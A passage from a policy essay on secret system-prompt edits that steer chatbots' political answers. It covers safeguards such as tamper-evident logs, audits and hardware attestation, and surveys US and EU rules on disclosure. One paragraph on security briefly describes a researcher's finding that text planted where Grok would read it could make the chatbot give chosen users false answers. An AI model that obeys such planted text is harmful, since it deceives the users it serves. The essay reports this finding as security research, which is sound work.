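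Requiring a second person to approve prompt edits does little when the company's leadership wants the edit. The lines added to Grok's prompt in July followed Musk's public complaints about its answers, and a colleague asked to approve them would have known that. The requirement works only if the second person can refuse without risking their job.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A public log records each version of the prompt with its date. To make tampering visible, the company can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

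$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, x_n, t_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the new prompt, $t_n$ is the time of the change, and $H$ is the program that calculates the hash. Suppose entry 40 adds an embarrassing political line and entry 41 removes it. If the company later deletes entry 40, the hash of entry 41 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. The company could recalculate them all, but anyone who had saved a later hash would see that the hash had changed.

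GitHub already links versions in a similar way, but the owner of a project can replace its history, and the person who enters the dates can falsify them. For convenience, Willison created the entries in his archive of Claude's prompts long afterwards and backdated them to when Anthropic published each prompt. He discloses this, but a company could do the same without saying so. Outsiders therefore need to keep their own dated copies.

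Camargo proposes that companies log and sign changes to prompts and to the rules governing output. With such a log, xAI could not have left the edited prompt out of the record when it restored an old one in May 2025. But if an instruction bypassed the log, the log would not show that anything was missing.

### Political tests before release

The New York Times ran its questions months after xAI had changed the prompt. Before a new prompt goes live, a company can ask a fixed set of political questions under the old and new prompts, repeat each question to allow for chance, and have someone examine any large shift.

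Comparing answers under two prompts is cheap. Asking the Times's 41 questions 20 times under each prompt takes 1,640 requests. If each request uses 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the total is about $32 at Grok 4's 2025 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is less than it would cost to read the answers.

Choosing the questions is harder. Survey questions asked outside a thread would probably have missed the effect of the July instruction to match a thread's tone. The test should include hostile threads, web searches and matching questions about both parties. It should also vary who seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel did.

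A company that tests a prompt learns about its effects but still decides whether to use it. If xAI had seen the rightward shift of 11 July in advance, it might have been satisfied with it. Publishing the test results with the prompt would at least let readers know that the company had expected the shift.

### Auditors inside the company

An outside auditor with access to a developer's internal systems can read filter settings, search rules, training examples, unpublished versions of the prompt and records of who changed what, none of which are in public files. Such an audit is the only measure that could have identified who made the May 2025 edit without relying on xAI's word.

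The auditor's usefulness depends on who appoints them and what they may publish. Inspectors in China, for example, work for a state that requires suppression. An auditor who is paid by the company and reports only to its managers might find a political instruction that the public never hears about. An auditor who checked only the current settings would also miss an instruction that was live for 12 hours between two visits, so the auditor needs the log too.

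### Proof that the published prompt is the one running

A company could publish a harmless prompt and use a different one. AI Futures Project expects ordinary corporate law to discourage this, because regulators and investors punish an explicit lie more severely than silence, and it wants whistleblower protection to reinforce the law. These measures may deter deliberate deception, but they would do less to prevent cases like the July 2025 file, which may have been incomplete because of carelessness.

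Attestation replaces trust in the company's word with a technical check. The model runs in a protected part of the server's hardware, which calculates hashes of the software and settings it has loaded. It signs them with a secret key that is meant to be out of the operator's reach. An auditor, or the user's own app, then compares the signed hashes with those of the published files. Camargo writes the signed statement as

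$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta), H(\mathcal{I}), H(\mathcal{S}), H(C), t\big)$$

where $\theta$ are the weights, $\mathcal{I}$ the rules that adjust or filter the output, $\mathcal{S}$ the settings for choosing tokens, $C$ the code that runs the service, and $t$ the time. $K$ is the key. The system prompt is not listed separately in this formula, but Camargo includes its hash in a longer list of what a company might commit to. For the purpose here, that hash is essential.

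Prompts that vary from user to user complicate the comparison. Claude's prompt has a slot for the current date, and in 2024 Grok's began with the user's name, X handle and location. Two people would get different hashes for otherwise identical prompts. The company can solve this by hashing the template with its slots empty and attesting the code that fills them in. Someone then has to read that code, because it could insert a political sentence for users in one state.

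Camargo did not build or test the system he proposed. He points out that attestation shows which rules ran, not whether they were fair. A signed hash would have confirmed that Grok was using its public July prompt lines and that DeepSeek was running the R1 weights it had released, which produced its stock statements.

| Measure | Failures it would catch | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | Secret lines in the prompt | Slant in weights, filters and search results |
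| Two-person approval | A lone employee's edit, as xAI described in February and May 2025 | Edits that the leadership wants |
| Tamper-evident log | Deleted versions, false dates, long gaps | Instructions that never enter the log |
| Political tests before release | Broad shifts, including those from retraining | Narrow edits on untested subjects; shifts the company accepts |
| Auditors with inside access | Hidden filters, trained-in slant, the author of an edit | Whatever they don't examine or may not publish |
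| Attestation | A published prompt that differs from the live one | Slant in a prompt or model that the company discloses |

The measures also depend on one another. With attestation but no publication, ordinary users can confirm only that some unknown text has not changed. A company that publishes its prompt without a log can swap the text and swap it back. Approval that the server enforces would be the most effective measure against a lone employee's edit, since it is the only one in the table that acts before the text reaches users and doesn't require anyone to guess the subject in advance.

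### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Security is a serious reason to keep a prompt private, because someone who knows how a chatbot's instructions fit together can exploit them. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that, because Grok's prompt contained each user's name and location, text planted where Grok would read it could make the chatbot give false answers to chosen people or to everyone in one country. But xAI had not yet published the prompt, so keeping it private had not stopped him from learning what it contained. Johnson's collection suggests that secrecy has the same weakness at other companies, and mostly hides prompts from people who don't try to extract them.

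Some parts of a system prompt should stay secret. AI Futures Project gives the example of a list of unusually dangerous bomb-making methods that a model must never mention. It would let companies redact such a list if they explained why and had outside experts confirm that the redacted text contained nothing else. An instruction about a politician or an election would rarely qualify for this exception.

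Competitors may also copy a good prompt. xAI accepted this risk when it released its files under a licence that lets others reuse them if they publish their own changes. Anthropic has kept publishing for more than two years, which suggests that it finds the risk acceptable. However, both companies chose what to release. Anthropic holds back the text for its tools, which may be the part rivals most want, so its record is weaker evidence that a company would accept the risk of publishing everything.

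The third concern is that users will learn the rules in order to get around them. Willison's experience with Fable 5.1 is mildly reassuring. The published prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a banner with a fast blue hedgehog and Claude declines to draw Sonic, a video-game character. Willison sent the same request, and Claude declined in almost the same words. But a single polite request is a weak test, and a rule about cartoon characters is easier to follow than a rule about politics.

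A less discussed drawback of publishing prompts is that people read motives into edits. Willison doubted it was a coincidence that the prompt's long section on song lyrics appeared within days of reports that music publishers were suing Anthropic. A company that dislikes such attention can move instructions to places outsiders don't see, such as the text for its tools or the model's training.

Developers already move instructions into training for ordinary reasons. dbreunig (2025) compared the prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that the newer one no longer included the earlier one's short fixes for common mistakes. One of those fixes addressed miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", a mistake Claude 4 still avoided without the instruction. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had fixed the problem in training. A developer could move a political instruction into training in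 the same way. Its removal from the public prompt would then make it look as if the developer had stopped steering the answers, even though the answers hadn't changed.

Camargo suggests that when a company has a good reason to withhold text, it should publish only the hash and show the text to authorised auditors. Everyone could then see when the withheld text changed, and the auditors could check whether the new version was still about bombs.

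## What do United States and European rules require?

The main American and European rules on AI do not require a company to tell the public when it edits a chatbot's system prompt. A US order of July 2025 deals with political instructions most directly, but it applies only to what federal agencies buy. European law also covers consumer chatbots, but its rules on manipulation, large models and online platforms apply only partly to system prompts.

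### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts. The order does not mention Grok. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers, and a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

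Agency heads may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

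That exception allows a slant that the user asked for or can easily see. Gab's Arya might meet this part of the definition if users could see its instructions, but its line on the Holocaust would break the truth-seeking principle. The February 2025 instruction to Grok would fail, because somebody wrote it on purpose and users did not see it. Inherited slant is harder to classify, because no one "intentionally" encoded it, yet the demand that models be neutral is not limited to intentional slant.

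The definition is also lopsided because its only example of a dogma is DEI, which under the order includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism." Most of the order's supporters would consider a rule partisan if it named only a conservative dogma.

### What vendors must disclose, and for which contracts

The order required the White House budget office to let vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing any of several documents, such as a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In December, the office's director set out two levels of disclosure in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

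At a minimum, an agency must ask for the acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. It does not have to ask for the system prompt. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for "system-level prompts", details of content filters, results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask a reseller what instructions it added to someone else's model. The guidance does not require the agency to publish any of this information.

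The guidance applies to language models that civilian and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations buy under solicitations or orders issued after 11 December 2025. Agencies should change older contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also excludes AI that a contractor incidentally uses for its own administration, and does not require agencies to apply the terms to models they get under a free open-source licence. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

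A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order it must then pay for the model's removal. But the agency depends heavily on what the vendor chooses to test and report. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### How agencies have applied it

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, tried three versions of a contract clause in 2026.

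| Version | Effort required | Rule on political judgments |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality | No intentional encoding of partisan or ideological judgments; names DEI as a dogma |
| June draft | The contractor must ensure neutrality | The same ban, extended by name to system prompts and training; no mention of DEI |
| Final clause, 28 September | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | None |

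The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), left out the order's exception for judgments the user can see, which made it stricter than the order it implemented. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the June draft tightened the duty again. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft barred contractors from embedding political judgments through training data, fine-tuning, search references, system prompts "or other configuration methods". This provision was the closest any of these texts came to a direct ban on steering by hidden instruction. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause dropped it.

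In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said the revisions reflected how unworkable the neutrality requirement was, both technically and contractually. Contractors often build on models that other companies trained, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may have to answer for models they do not control.

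Some of the old approach survives. Contractors must still supply documents on the "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will she could not interpret. It can suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

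The final clause also comes close to requiring contractors to report prompt changes. They have seven days to tell the government about any "material change that materially increases" bias in the answers, and they must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements, which would cover a model trained to pass China's tests.

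However, the contractor decides whether a change is material, and it may not consider its own one-line edit material. Seven days is also long compared with the May 2025 edit to Grok, which lasted less than a day. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts, on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

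By contrast, the Pentagon issued template contract language on 20 October that keeps both of the order's principles, and its procurement chief called compliance mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Units can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A company that sells the same chatbot to the Pentagon and through GSA may therefore face two different standards of neutrality.

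These terms were only weeks old by the end of October, too recent to show how strictly officials would enforce them. Earlier purchases do not suggest that a record of steering much influenced officials' decisions. An opinion article in The New Republic (2026) notes that the administration gave xAI the cheapest deal in its AI purchasing programme a couple of months after Grok praised Hitler.

### Missouri's letters and the consumer-fraud theory

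Officials have also tried to apply laws against deceptive business practices to consumer chatbots. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." His office complained in a press release that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. It also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but did not include it in that list. According to The New Republic, all four chatbots ranked him last.

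Bailey argued that the answers ignored Trump's record, including the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the chatbots cited "shylock", an antisemitic slur Trump used in a speech, and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. People can weigh these facts differently, so the ranking is an opinion and seems unlikely to deceive a consumer who asked for one. The press release accused the companies of "manipulated" fact-checking, but a low ranking is not evidence that a company instructed its chatbot to produce it.

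Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points to a contradiction between Bailey and the Republican congressman Jim Jordan. Bailey was in effect complaining that the companies didn't censor their models enough, while Jordan was pursuing many of the same companies for allegedly suppressing right-wing views.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, proposed a more careful version of the theory on 1 July 2026. As The New Republic describes it, a company that advertises a chatbot as accurate and then steers it towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving its customers. This would fit the Grok edit of February 2025 well, because Musk had just advertised Grok 3 as truth-seeking. But the proposal mentions xAI only once, in a footnote that quotes its marketing. The proposed policy statement would explain how the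 FTC reads existing law. It would not require companies to publish their prompts, though a company could protect itself by disclosing an instruction before anyone complained.

### Is a system prompt protected speech?

A company facing such a case could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its prompt as editorial judgment, just as it protects a newspaper editor's choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's posts on a platform as expression. It also said that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance.

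The argument for treating a prompt as speech is stronger than for most chatbot output, because a person wrote the prompt and meant something by it. Courts have not settled whether the chatbot's answers count as speech. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asked whether a company still expresses itself when it hands decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

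If the argument succeeds, it would protect both the instruction about Musk and Trump and Anthropic's rules on even-handedness, because the Constitution protects editorial choices whether or not they are fair. It would not protect a false statement in an advertisement. xAI would also find the argument difficult to make, because it has called the edit unauthorised and can hardly defend it as its own editorial judgment.

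A law requiring developers to publish their hidden instructions would have a better chance of surviving than one requiring neutrality, but a court could still strike it down. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's company, against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. California could argue that publishing a prompt word for word is different, because the company would disclose a fact about its product without having to describe its views.

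The federal government can choose what it buys, so an agency doesn't have to pay for a chatbot that lectures its staff. It has less freedom to use contracts to punish a company for what it says elsewhere. The New Republic reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Although that dispute began when Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand, not over its chatbot's political answers, and the two sides later reached an agreement, it shows that a supplier has reason to take the government's displeasure seriously.

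### Are officials who demand neutrality steering too?

Under the order, an official who works for a president with strong views on the matter decides what counts as ideological. McSherry told Will that the GSA's wording could become a euphemism for refusing to work with companies whose content officials dislike. The New Republic cites an argument from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that a vague standard acts as a constant threat and leads companies to do more than the rule requires. Vague Chinese rules give companies a similar reason to block too much, though the penalties there are far heavier and apply to every public chatbot.

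The defence of the order is that it affects only government purchases and allows disclosed slants. This is a fair answer for prompts, because a company can easily write one for federal agencies and another for everyone else. It is less convincing for training. Few companies would want to train a second model for the government, so changes made to win a federal contract could end up in the consumer app.

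Bailey's letters are closer to political steering than the order is. In them, he objected to an unfavourable opinion of a named politician and threatened legal action over it. If a company had changed its chatbot's answer in response, a state official would have steered that answer. The order is more mixed. Much of it calls for accuracy and openness, but its choice of example gives companies a reason to avoid one side's ideas. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar judgment about the GSA's final clause, telling Will that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor but that the shorter text gave officials less room to do so.

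### The May 2025 edit under the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, so it was in force when someone edited Grok's prompt that May, but the fines for breaking it, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, did not apply until August. A system must meet several conditions together to fall under the ban.

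The system must first use a subliminal technique, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A hidden instruction is not subliminal in the usual sense, because the user can read every word of the answer it produces. An instruction to present a baseless claim as real could well be deceptive. Whether the deception was purposeful depends on its author's motive, which remains unknown, not on whether xAI authorised the edit.

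The technique must also aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The case against Grok is weak on this point, because a changed opinion is not yet a decision and nobody has shown that Grok's replies about South Africa led any reader to vote, donate or do anything else differently.

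Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The Act's introductory text mentions harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests in particular. Other harms can also count, so a court could include harm to a group that becomes a target of hatred. But it would need a plausible explanation of how Grok's replies led to a decision and how that decision led, or was likely to lead, to the harm. On the public evidence, the May edit probably did not break Article 5.

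The article might cover a different instruction, such as one that made a chatbot give people in one region the wrong election date. The answer would be deceptive, some people would miss the vote because of it, and losing the chance to vote is arguably a significant harm. Slanted emphasis is much harder to fit into the article, even when it shifts opinion, because each reader's decision has many causes. An instruction as subtle as the one in the empty-homes example would impair people's judgment without their knowledge, but there would be almost no evidence that it had changed a particular decision.

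### What the duties on models and platforms add

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply to the model, so they don't require anyone to publish a consumer app's prompt. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on society as a whole.

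The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, goes further. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, and defines it to include distorting beliefs as well as behaviour. Companies that sign the chapter also commit to giving the AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt and describes how they intend the model to behave. xAI signed only this chapter.

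The Code therefore covers the system prompt, but only as part of a report to a regulator. Companies must update the report when they have reason to think their risk assessment no longer holds, and normally every six months for their most capable models. An edit made and reversed between two reports could go unnoticed, unless the company regards it as a serious risk.

The Digital Services Act also covers Grok because it posts its replies on X. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to elections and public debate every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks. The Commission can inspect a platform's algorithms and demand an explanation of them, which should be enough to obtain a prompt. Platforms must also explain to users how their recommendation systems rank posts, but instructions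 for how a chatbot writes are not ranking rules. Conversations in Grok's separate app are not posts on X, so these duties cover them less clearly.

European authorities first responded to Grok's output rather than to the instructions behind it. In July 2025, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission after it generated insults about Polish politicians. That November, Paris prosecutors added Holocaust-denying posts by Grok to an existing investigation of X. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, so the prosecutors did not need to show who had steered the chatbot.

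On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's use on X because people had used Grok to make sexualised images. One question in the investigation is whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features, which could also matter for political answers. By then, neither the Commission nor the French prosecutors had announced a finding of political steering.

### Who must tell what to whom

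California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main state law that requires large developers to publish information about their models. They must post a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model (the most powerful kind). Both documents focus on catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to include system prompts in either document or to announce changes to those prompts.

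| Rule | Who must tell | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and budget-office guidance | Companies that sell models to federal agencies | Basic documents; the system prompt if the agency asks | The agency |
| GSA clause | Contractors | Changes that materially increase bias; new or replaced models; changes made for foreign governments | The contracting officer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation; the system prompt if they signed the safety chapter | The AI Office |
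| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms, including X | Risk assessments; how algorithms work, on demand | The Commission; the public gets a redacted report later |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Safety framework and model reports | The public |

The public disclosures in the table do not have to include the prompt, which goes only to officials. The AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to a machine, but not what its owner has told it to say. If someone repeated the May 2025 edit on only the public version of Grok, the GSA clause would not apply, because no agency would be using that version. xAI might have to explain the edit to the Commission afterwards, but none of these rules would require it to tell the users who received the altered answers.
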